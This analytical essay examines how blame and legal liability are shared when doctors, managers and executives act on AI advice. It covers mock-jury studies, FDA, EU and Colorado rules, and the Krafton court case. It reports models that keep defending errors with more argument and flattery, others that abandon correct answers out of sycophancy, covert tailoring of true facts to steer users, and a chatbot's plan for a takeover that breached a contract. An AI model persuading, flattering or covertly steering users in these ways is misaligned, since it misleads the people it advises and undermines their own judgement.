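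The stock experiment is harder to classify. The facts were true and on the screen, so participants could inspect the reasons. But the researchers had assigned the model's ranking arbitrarily, so the tailored reasons were no evidence of which ranking suited the participant. If they had assigned a different ranking, the model would have connected the same person's job and values to that one instead. Participants who took the personal details as a sign that the advice suited them were mistaken, and they couldn't have known it from the conversation.

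A manager can test for this by asking the advisor to make an equally strong case for the other candidate, using the same facts about her team and priorities. If she finds the second case as convincing as the first, how well an argument fits her priorities is no reason to prefer either candidate. She may still choose the first candidate, but she should be able to give a different reason.

A decision seems to be a person's own if she would still stand by her reasons after learning how the conversation had steered her. A manager who learns that her chatbot was designed to favour cheaper candidates might conclude that she would have promoted the same person anyway. If she wouldn't have, the employer that set the chatbot's aim bears much of the blame. She still owes the rejected candidate an explanation, and she may be at fault for skipping an easy check.

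The maker of an AI advisor can't cite a standard disclaimer as proof that the user decided freely. In the stock experiment, the instructions required the model to remind every participant periodically that the decision was theirs, and many changed their ranking anyway. Because every participant was supposed to get the reminders, the experiment can't show whether they helped a little.

People seldom seem to hand over their judgement completely. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that an exchange could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Rates were much higher for personal subjects such as relationships. Some users, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", regretted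 sending messages that the model had written for them.

These are consumer conversations, so the rates may differ at work. The study also looked for potential harm in transcripts, which usually don't show what people did afterwards. It wasn't designed to detect milder influence like that in the stock experiment, where people weighed the options themselves and still moved towards the model's choice.

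### How a model can defend its errors and also give way

The model in the BCG study wouldn't concede, but in other research, models abandoned right answers to agree with a user. The same training could produce both behaviors. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma and colleagues note that this can encourage sycophancy. In their data from Claude, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion.

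People who rate a model's answers often can't check whether they are true, so they may reward answers that sound thorough, confident and friendly. They may prefer a longer, more reassuring defence of the original answer when a user expresses a general doubt, and agreement when the user proposes a different answer. This explanation is plausible but not established, though it fits the chest-pain case. The doctor wrote that the man looked grey, without proposing a diagnosis, and the model reassured her. If she had written that she thought he was having a heart attack, the model might well have agreed.

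Users also contribute to the problem. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded, apparently because they thought its position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it. Arguing back may therefore help a manager keep her own opinion, even if the model never concedes. It could also lead her to reject good advice, and the experiments can't show whether people who argue back reject more good advice or bad, because the questions had no right answers.

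The two failures affect responsibility differently. When a model defends an error against a user's sound objection, the user bears less responsibility because she tried to check, and the maker bears more because it can test how the model handles thousands of objections. Her effort excuses her less if the answer was in a document on her desk. Stackpole's article also raises the concern that persuasion bombing blurs accountability. If a consultant objects, receives ten paragraphs of analysis and gives in, the record may look as if she had carefully reviewed and approved the recommendation.

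When a model defers to a user, any error usually began with the user. Suppose a manager suspects that an employee who works from home is lazy, tells a chatbot so and gets a well-argued plan for a formal warning. The chatbot has only argued for what she already suspected. She can't claim that an independent advisor supported the warning, and she is about as responsible for it as if she had never asked. The chatbot's maker may also be at fault, particularly if it sold the system as a second opinion, because she thought her judgment had been checked when it hadn't.

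A transcript can help tell these cases apart by showing who first proposed the decision. But a manager can also reveal her preference through a question, such as how to document an employee's poor attitude.

### Proposed remedies

The BCG researchers recommend that people check facts outside the chat. As with medical advice, this is the best way to catch a factual error, but it works less well for a choice between two good candidates. A manager can check what each candidate has done, but she can't look up which one to prefer. If she wrote down her own ranking before consulting the AI, as some doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did with their diagnoses, she could at least see whether her ranking changed.

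They also suggest instructing the model to give neutral, academic responses instead of confident narratives. Instructions can make a large difference. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory with models that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but telling them to provide only accurate information made them much less able to promote the theories. However, without that instruction, those models had been free to lie. An instruction to be accurate can't do as much to stop a model from making an honest-looking mistake or selecting true facts to fit the user, as GPT-5.4 did in the stock experiment.

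A neutral tone may not help much either. In that experiment, changing the tone did not reliably affect decisions, but changing which reasons the model connected to the user did. A better instruction might be to leave out personal details and give the best case for each option at equal length. Rahman and colleagues suggest that systems show an unpersonalised version alongside the personalised one and let users see, correct or remove the information about themselves.

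Another recommendation is to train employees to recognise persuasive tactics. This might help them discount flattery or notice that an apology has changed nothing. But the investors recognised the tailoring without resisting it, and Rahman and colleagues cite several experiments in which labels or warnings failed to remove the influence of AI-written text. An employer that relies on training would leave managers with the hardest part, which is resisting the tactics they recognise.

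The BCG researchers propose that employers run "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the advisor's output and raise counterarguments. This relieves the person in the conversation, who may be tired or under pressure, of some of the work of questioning the advice. To add much, a judge agent should receive the original documents but not the manager's preferred answer. Even then, the manager may have to choose between two fluent arguments, so the judge agent's most useful output would be a short list of claims for her to check.

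Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect a chatbot's covert persuasion by auditing its responses, because the persuasion has to appear in what it writes. An employer could submit the same promotion case many times, swapping only the candidates' salaries, and check whether the recommendation switches to whoever is paid less. A manager could hardly discover this from her own few conversations, so the employer and the chatbot's maker are mainly responsible for checking. If the employer wrote a hidden instruction to favor lower-paid candidates, someone outside the company would have to run the test.

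## Whom people blame afterwards

A doctor or manager may deserve less blame for a bad decision if an AI advisor steered her into it, but that won't help her much if patients, colleagues and juries blame her anyway. Researchers study whom people blame mainly by giving members of the public a short account of some harm and asking who was at fault. The accounts mostly feature a single output or a piece of written advice rather than a conversation, so the findings apply to the chest-pain case only by analogy.

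### Radiologists who disagree with the software

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed signs of lung cancer, and the patient died after the delay in treatment. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and others that the system had found it.

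In the brain-bleed case, jurors sided with the patient just over 56% of the time when the account mentioned no AI and 50% of the time when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could easily be chance. They sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had missed it. In the lung-cancer case, they did so 78.7% of the time when the AI had flagged the abnormality. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" because the radiologist made the same mistake in every version.

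Some penalty seems fair, because a radiologist who rejects a correct warning had evidence that a radiologist working alone lacks. But how strong that evidence was depends on how often the warnings are right. If only 28% of a system's warnings are right, as in the calculation based on Cortico Health Technologies' test, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually correct. Jurors who know only that this warning was right will probably overestimate how much it should have worried her.

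Some participants also learned the AI's error rates. Among those who read that the AI had missed the bleed too, half supported the patient, but only one-third did if they were also told its false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Perhaps they reasoned that a bleed missed by a system that seldom misses one must have been hard to see. Bernstein suggests that error rates remind people that AI isn't perfect, which makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it, but in this case the radiologist had agreed with the AI.

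That inference could mislead them in the chest-pain case, where the model missed the heart attack because the doctor had typed in the wrong time. The hospital might tell a jury that its model misses very few heart attacks, which would make this one sound difficult to catch.

### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, from the same line of research, tested whether a radiologist's way of working affects blame. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected an AI system's correct warning of a brain bleed. The patient then received a drug that is dangerous for someone with a bleed, and suffered permanent brain damage. Of those told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the warning already on display, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist had read the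 scan before seeing the warning and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the figures above give 41%.

The radiologist whom jurors judged more leniently had missed the bleed twice. Jurors may have given credit for the independent first opinion, the second look, or both, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Judging a doctor partly by her method is reasonable, because she controls it more than the result. But jurors may be rewarding a method that doesn't help patients much, since committing to an answer first didn't improve diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

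The experiment also covered only a radiologist who kept a wrong opinion despite correct advice. A doctor can make the opposite mistake and drop a sound opinion when the AI disagrees. A record of her first opinion might then be the most damaging evidence against her.

### Accepting advice that turns out to be wrong

The doctor in the chest-pain case followed wrong advice, and people seem to judge that more kindly than rejecting correct advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that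 decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with members of the public in the US and Germany. They also included 248 German hospital doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. These are the average ratings, with one obvious misprint corrected:

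| Advice and decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

All four groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. Rejecting the unusual dose gave the doctor no clear protection, even though it meant giving the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues present the newer American results as a replication, and the order is the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Americans may have become less impressed by medical AI, although the two surveys were also worded differently.

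The model recommended discharge, and most people would probably see that as standard care for a man with a normal tracing and troponin. On this evidence, jurors might find the doctor's decision fairly reasonable, at least until they heard about the nurse's note.

Together, these experiments suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid blame should agree with the machine. Jurors partly excuse her mistake if she accepted wrong advice, but judge her more harshly if she rejected correct advice. Each juror's verdict may be defensible, but doctors already tend to follow wrong suggestions, and this pattern of blame gives them another reason to do so.

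### When the AI can't take the blame

Those participants could judge only the doctor. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for a harm among the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four stories, about a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

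Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One participant assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". Participants blamed the AI more often in the two stories where the company had helped to cause the harm (37% and 40% of judgements) than in the two where the company hadn't (10% and 16%).

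The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three. Many people moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim, which Nguyen and colleagues call "blame leakage". Their estimate of how often this happened runs from 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, because it depends on where the AI's share ought to go. Three participants who started with the same percentages show the difference:

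| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first division | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A, second division | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant B, second division | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant C, second division | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. B increased everyone's share in proportion, so the victim and user each took a little of the AI's share. C lowered the company's share and put much more blame on the victim and user. If the company should inherit all of the AI's blame, B and C both moved blame to the wrong people, as happened in 73% of the judgements. If increasing the shares in proportion is acceptable, only C did, and the figure is 27%.

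Anyone who thinks that makers and employers share responsibility has a reason to prefer the higher figure. The company chose to deploy the AI and could limit what it did, much as an employer can with an employee. The lower figure is harder to dismiss because it excludes people who kept their original proportions. However, some participants may have changed their minds, and no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. The percentages also exclude the many judgements that never blamed the AI. When those are included, leakage occurred in about 18% of judgements on the stricter standard and 7% on the looser one.

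In the chest-pain case, the user is the doctor. A juror might at first assign 15% of the fault to the model for its reassuring answer about the man's grey face. After learning that a model can't be at fault, the juror might shift some of that 15% to the doctor, and perhaps even some to the patient for not mentioning when his pain began. The doctor would then be a moral crumple zone, although nobody had set out to protect the company.

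A model that converses like a person may attract more blame. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* described an AI system named Tony as a fun-loving guitar player that could make intentional decisions, and found that seeing a mind in an AI increases the blame people put on it. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between the two, but they asked whether participants saw a mind in the AI systems they used every day, not in the ones in the stories. If conversational advisors do attract more blame, more of it will have to shift elsewhere once a court rules that the AI cannot be held responsible.

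### Punishing people who followed bad advice

Early research compared AI advisors with human ones but largely left out the people they advised. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), 200 participants read about judges who had followed advice from either a computer program or another judge on whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed the program and the human advisor to a similar degree, but thought the human was more responsible for doing the task properly. They rated only the advisors, so the study can't show whether they blamed the judges less for following advice.

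Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied the people who took the advice, with real money at stake. Decision-makers could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice favouring one option, written by a person or by GPT-4. Another 633 people then evaluated the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, with the decision-maker losing three points for each one spent.

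Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 when the person had been encouraged to make that choice and 6.12 when the person had been advised against it. Following bad advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring good advice increased it, much as in the radiology experiments.

Evaluators spent about the same amount on punishing the decision-maker whether the bad advice came from a person (4.35 points) or from GPT-4 (4.33 points). They saw human advisors as slightly more responsible than AI advisors. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they gave an average rating of 37.8 for human advice and 35.7 for AI advice, on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the advisor is). This two-point gap may be too small to change how much people will spend to punish someone.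 The punishment question also mentioned only the decision-maker, which may have led evaluators to think less about the advisor.

A manager who blames an unfair dismissal on a chatbot might therefore get about as much sympathy as one who blames a colleague. This is a cautious guess, because the evidence comes from a game about small sums in which the selfish people knew exactly what they were doing. The evaluators also knew which option the advice had favoured but never read it, so they couldn't take into account how persuasive it was. That may matter a great deal when the advice comes from a long conversation.

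### What the deciders feel

People who take advice from an AI seldom say that it is responsible for the result. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 348 people in Japan make 50 predictions each with AI advice, for example about whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 whether the AI was responsible for the outcome, and the averages were only about 1 to 1.7. Giving the advisors faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change the ratings. But participants couldn't reply to the advisors, so the study didn't test the effect of a two-way conversation.

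People can refuse to blame the AI and still not feel fully responsible themselves. The students in Douer and Meyer's experiment felt less responsible when they had a good classification system, and German trainee doctors described relief when a model agreed with them. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, 300 participants read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with little AI involvement to 3.87 with a lot, and psychological ownership of the decision fell from 5.66 to 3.88. But the scenarios stated how much authority the human kept, so the participants may partly have been repeating what they had read.

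Managers may think that a human advisor protects them from blame better than an AI does. Leib and colleagues cite work by Aschauer and others in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms. But in an earlier experiment by Leib and colleagues, people felt that they shared responsibility as much with AI advisors as with human ones. Both findings could be true, since a manager choosing an advisor may be thinking about what her boss will accept rather than how responsible she will feel.

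Evidence on regret suggests that relying on AI can feel worse afterwards than relying on a person. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), participants considered a new employee's choice between asking an AI and asking an expert. They expressed regret more often when the employee had chosen the AI, whether or not that was the norm in the workplace. Some said they had overestimated the AI, while others blamed the expert. These findings are themes from written answers, so they help explain how people account for their choices but are weak evidence of how strongly they feel.

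Regret is also hard to count in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in people's exchanges with Claude, but counted it only when it was explicitly linked to something the user had done because of the AI. A remark like "I'm so stupid" didn't count on its own. This rule avoids false positives, but it misses people who followed the AI and blame only themselves, as a conscientious doctor might well do. None of these ratings measures guilt either, because someone can accept full responsibility for a decision and still feel that she did nothing wrong.

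### What a transcript might change

A jury in the chest-pain case could read all six of the doctor's messages. The double-reading experiment is the closest available test of how jurors might respond, because its jurors also saw evidence of the defendant's own thinking. By analogy, jurors might be more lenient with the doctor because her questions show that she was thinking for herself.

The radiologist looked at the scan again, whereas the doctor only asked the model again. A doctor who read the nurse's notes instead of asking the model again would have a much better defence, even though the transcript would look less impressive.

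The transcript could also count against the doctor. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle's Path Model of Blame, people judging an unintended harm ask whether someone caused it, had a duty to prevent it, and could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model predicts fairly well which of two parties gets more of the blame. If the doctor had used a risk score instead, jurors would have to guess whether she had seen anything wrong. Her message about the patient's grey face shows that she had, which makes it much easier to argue that she could have examined him again.

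But jurors could also read the answer that reassured her. Leib and colleagues note that people tend to see an act as less intentional when it follows persuasion. A juror who finds the model's reply persuasive may understand why she stopped worrying, and may want to hold the model's maker responsible. The leakage experiment suggests that some jurors would instead blame the model itself, and then shift part of that blame back to her.

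Hindsight makes dropping a worry look like a worse decision than it was. Suppose a doctor raises a worry with an AI model about each of 20 patients, and drops it each time after getting a sensible answer. Nineteen patients recover at home, and nobody reads their transcripts. The worry about the twentieth turns out to be right, and a jury reads that transcript. To judge the doctor fairly, the jury would need to know how often such worries turn out to be unfounded, just as the radiologist's jury needed to know the AI's error rate. Otherwise doctors may learn to protect themselves in court by not telling the model their doubts, which would make its advice worse.

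A mock-jury experiment could test this directly. Every juror would read about the same patient, the same advice and the same heart attack, but in one of four versions:

- The doctor sees only a low risk score.
- She has a conversation with the model and raises no doubts.
- She raises a doubt and drops it when the model reassures her.
- She raises the same doubt, examines the patient again and finds nothing.

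Comparing the second and third versions would show how much a dropped doubt adds to the blame she receives, and the fourth would show whether acting on the doubt protects her from blame. Half of the jurors should also learn that she didn't read the nurse's note, because they may care more about that than about anything in the transcript.

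## What the law requires of clinicians and managers

A real jury has less freedom than the participants in these experiments. If the man with chest pain sued his doctor in the United States, the judge would instruct the jurors to decide whether she was negligent. The patient would have to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, that her failure caused his injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. Nobody would dispute that a doctor owes her patient a duty or that the law compensates heart damage, so the lawyers would argue about whether she met the standard of care and whether her failure caused the damage.

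### Following or overriding the advisor

The standard of care is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would do in the same circumstances. English courts usually accept a doctor's decision if a responsible body of doctors would have made it too, provided that their reasons stand up to logical scrutiny. American states word the test differently, and many give great weight to what doctors customarily do. All these tests are about the care the patient received, so it makes no difference in itself whether the doctor got an idea from a textbook, a colleague or a language model.

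The man's lawyer would therefore ask expert witnesses whether a competent emergency doctor would send such a patient home after one troponin test without reading the nurse's notes. They would probably say no. The model's recommendation would be a weak defence, because it depended on the doctor's failure to read the notes.

A patient must also prove that the doctor's negligence caused the harm. In an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor refused to examine a man who had unknowingly drunk tea containing arsenic. The refusal was negligent, but the hospital wasn't liable because the man would have died even with prompt treatment. The patient with chest pain would have to show that the nurse's note would have led his doctor to order a second test, and that keeping him in hospital would have limited the damage to his heart.

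An expert could investigate this by giving the same model the same facts, but with the correct time, and seeing whether it recommends a second test. The result would only be suggestive, because the model's answers vary and its maker may have updated it since the original conversation.

The legal risk of following or overriding a model depends on whether its advice matches normal practice. Suppose a model recommends five times the usual dose of a drug. A doctor who gives that dose and harms her patient will need a better reason than the model's advice for departing from normal practice. If she gives the usual dose instead, she is fairly safe from liability, even if the higher dose would have saved the patient. When the model recommends the usual dose, she is safe if she follows it but risks liability if she overrides it without a good reason. A cautious doctor will therefore use the model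 mainly to confirm what she would normally do. Mock jurors were less consistent and gave no clear protection to a doctor who rejected unusual advice.

Accepted practice can also change, and courts sometimes require a precaution before it becomes common. In a 1932 American case, the owner of two tugboats was liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. A court could eventually reason the same way about a doctor who dismisses a reliable model's warning without looking into it. The doctor would then have a duty to consider the advice, but not a duty to follow it.

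### The American rule on independent review

Whether a regulator examines an advisor before doctors use it depends partly on how well they can check it themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports professionals' decisions. The agency gives its current reading of the exemption in non-binding guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the software must:

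1. not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the waveform of a heart tracing
2. display or analyse medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines
3. support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it
4. enable the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it

The doctor in the chest-pain case described the tracing in words, and the FDA treats a professional's written reading of a tracing as ordinary medical information. A model designed to analyse the tracing itself would not qualify for the decision-support exemption from medical device regulation.

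Independent review is a bigger obstacle. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can allow it, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to check the advice, and automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. One of its examples is close to the chest-pain case. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An advisor made to tell emergency doctors which patients can go home tonight would almost certainly be a device too, even if it could discuss its advice well.

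For less urgent decisions, a conversation could meet the condition, but the chance to ask for reasons isn't enough. The FDA recommends that makers describe which facts the software needs, how to obtain them, and how the software was developed and tested. It also recommends that each output show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. A language model could do this better than a fixed score, for example by flagging a time as approximate or by citing a guideline, with its date, that the doctor can open.

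The model's own explanation of its recommendation is less useful. A doctor who reads only that explanation has reviewed an argument for the recommendation rather than its basis. Reviewing the basis "independently" seems to require facts and sources that she can judge for herself. The FDA hasn't settled this. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, lists AI among the subjects missing from the guidance and notes that the agency still hasn't defined a time-critical decision.

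The exemption also depends on what the maker intends the software to do, but doctors can use a general chatbot for almost anything. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that two popular language models readily gave the kind of decision support that a medical device would, although the FDA had authorised no language model for that purpose. The agency has since begun to clear such products. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what UpDoc describes as the first medical-device software in which a language model interacts with patients.

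An AI that holds a conversation is harder to test than one that produces a score. In a discussion paper reported by MedTech Dive, the FDA acknowledges that a generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* compares the proposed solution to the way clinicians earn their credentials. Makers would test the system on large sets of cases, then confirm the results by methods ranging from a review of past cases to a study of new patients. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for continuous monitoring afterwards.

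The model's regulatory status doesn't determine who compensates the man with the heart attack, but lawyers can use it in their arguments. If the model was exempt from FDA review because doctors can check its advice, its maker can argue that this doctor should have checked it. If the model counts as a device because emergency doctors have too little time to check, she can cite that in her defence, though it would hardly excuse her for not reading the nurse's note.

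### New rules in Europe and Colorado

The European Union puts more of the burden on makers and deployers. Article 14 of its AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems intended for emergency triage, hiring, promotion or dismissal.

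These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as promotion and triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires more than a user's freedom to ignore a chatbot's advice, because overriding a system is only one part of effective oversight. A maker would struggle to show that it had designed its model to keep users alert to automation bias if the model produced more argument and flattery each time a user objected, as GPT-4 did with the consultants. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding promotions gives it a high-risk purpose, and can then take on the maker's duties under the Act as well as its own.

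Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't provide compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI and withdrew it in 2025, so an injured patient has to rely on national negligence law and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The revised directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

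Under the directive, the maker of a defective product can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from that person afterwards. A warning also can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling doctors to verify everything would not be a complete defence for the maker of an AI advisor.

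A maker might still argue that wrong advice is bad information, not a defective product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021, under the old directive, when it held that a mistake in a newspaper column didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it was hurt. A language model is different because the software itself produces the advice, and a patient could complain about its design, such as its failure to ask exactly when the pain began. Courts will have to decide whether that difference is enough to defeat the maker's argument. The new directive also does little for an employee who loses a promotion, because it covers injury and damage to property or data but not lost pay on its own.

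Colorado comes closer than most places to writing shared responsibility into law. In May 2026 it replaced its earlier AI act with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including those about jobs and health care. If such a decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, a court divides the fault between the system's developer and its deployer according to what each contributed.

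Dividing fault this way suits a case where a chatbot downgrades older candidates and the employer never tests it for that. It wouldn't help the man with chest pain unless the model had discriminated against him. It is also unclear how to measure each party's contribution when the manager's own questions shaped the advice. The American Medical Association's proposals would cover ordinary medical errors, but they are only requests to legislators.

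### Krafton and the $250 million payout

The best-documented case of an executive acting on a chatbot's plan involves the South Korean video game company Krafton. In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind *Subnautica*, for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. To protect that payout, the contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations. Krafton could dismiss them only for narrowly defined reasons. The following account comes from a Delaware court's judgment, Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*.

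In May 2025 Krafton's finance team estimated that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger a payout of about $192 million, or $242 million in the best case. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, already thought the company had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". He began to consider firing the three men. On 2 June Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned him that even a justified dismissal would probably not cancel the payout, and might lead to a lawsuit and damage the company's reputation.

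Kim then asked ChatGPT. Its first answer, much like Park's, was that the payout would be difficult to cancel, and Kim complained to Park about it. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a smaller payout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT produced a strategy that included presenting the dispute as a defence of quality and fans' trust, locking the studio out of its publishing platform, and preparing material for a legal defence. It also advised seeking outside consultation.

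Krafton followed most of the plan over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites that falsely claimed the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. It took control of the studio's account on Steam, where the studio sold its games, to prevent the studio from releasing the game. Its lawyers sent the founders a letter of demands, and staff collected evidence about Cleveland's film projects. On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three men. The only reason it gave was that they meant to release the game too early.

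After the former shareholders' representative sued, Krafton changed its reasons, arguing that the founders had secretly given up their jobs and that all three men had downloaded company data. In March 2026 Vice Chancellor Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them. The downloads were wrong, but the contract's definition required an intent to deceive, and the men had only meant to protect the studio's work. Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and extended the period for earning the payout by 258 days.

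Krafton breached the contract by dismissing the three men without a valid reason and seizing control of the studio. This would have been a breach even if a colleague had written the plan, and if Kim had read the plan but honoured the contract, there would have been no breach. The chat mattered as evidence of motive. An employer can justify a dismissal by misconduct it discovers later, but only if it would have dismissed the person for that misconduct. Krafton's executives testified that they would have fired the men over the downloads. Will didn't believe them, and cited the ChatGPT plan among the evidence that Krafton's real aim was to avoid the payout.

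The judgment doesn't establish that ChatGPT changed its advice under pressure, although its answers began with caution and ended with a takeover plan. Kim had deleted the first chat, and the plan answered a different question, about what to do if there was no deal. An advisor can answer each question sensibly enough and still help someone towards a decision that its first answer weighed against. Kim's case for sharing the blame would be weak either way, because both Park and ChatGPT had pointed out the difficulty before he acted.

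The parties settled before the court reached the question of damages. Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds* reports that the plaintiff withdrew the suit on 30 June 2026 and that the amount is undisclosed. The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026) reports that everyone working at the studio will get a bonus, including people who joined after the sale, and that Gill is leaving. *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled* (Zwiezen, 2026) adds that Krafton will pay the bonuses in three annual instalments. Because of the settlement, no court will decide whether Krafton also broke a separate promise not to act mainly to deprive the sellers of their payout.

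### When directors may rely on advice

Relying on advice can be a defence when shareholders accuse a company's directors of making a careless decision. Krafton's shareholders didn't bring the case, though, and relying on advice is no defence to breaking a contract. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. Directors can also rely on any other person if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise.

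Delaware's Supreme Court listed several limits to this protection in a 2000 case about a severance payment at Disney. Directors lose it, for example, if they didn't rely on the expert, didn't rely in good faith, or missed a problem so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. In a 1985 case, directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. The court held that the talk wasn't a report they could rely on, because he hadn't studied the terms properly.

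Software almost certainly can't count as an expert under this rule, because the rule refers to a "person". A consultant also has a professional reputation to lose and can be sued for bad advice, which gives directors a reason for trust that they don't have with a chatbot. This difference weakens the argument that software should count because a company can choose a model carefully and test its competence, perhaps more thoroughly than it tests a consultant's. Conversation may make the difference harder to notice, because a chatbot that answers follow-up questions seems much more like a consultant than a spreadsheet does.

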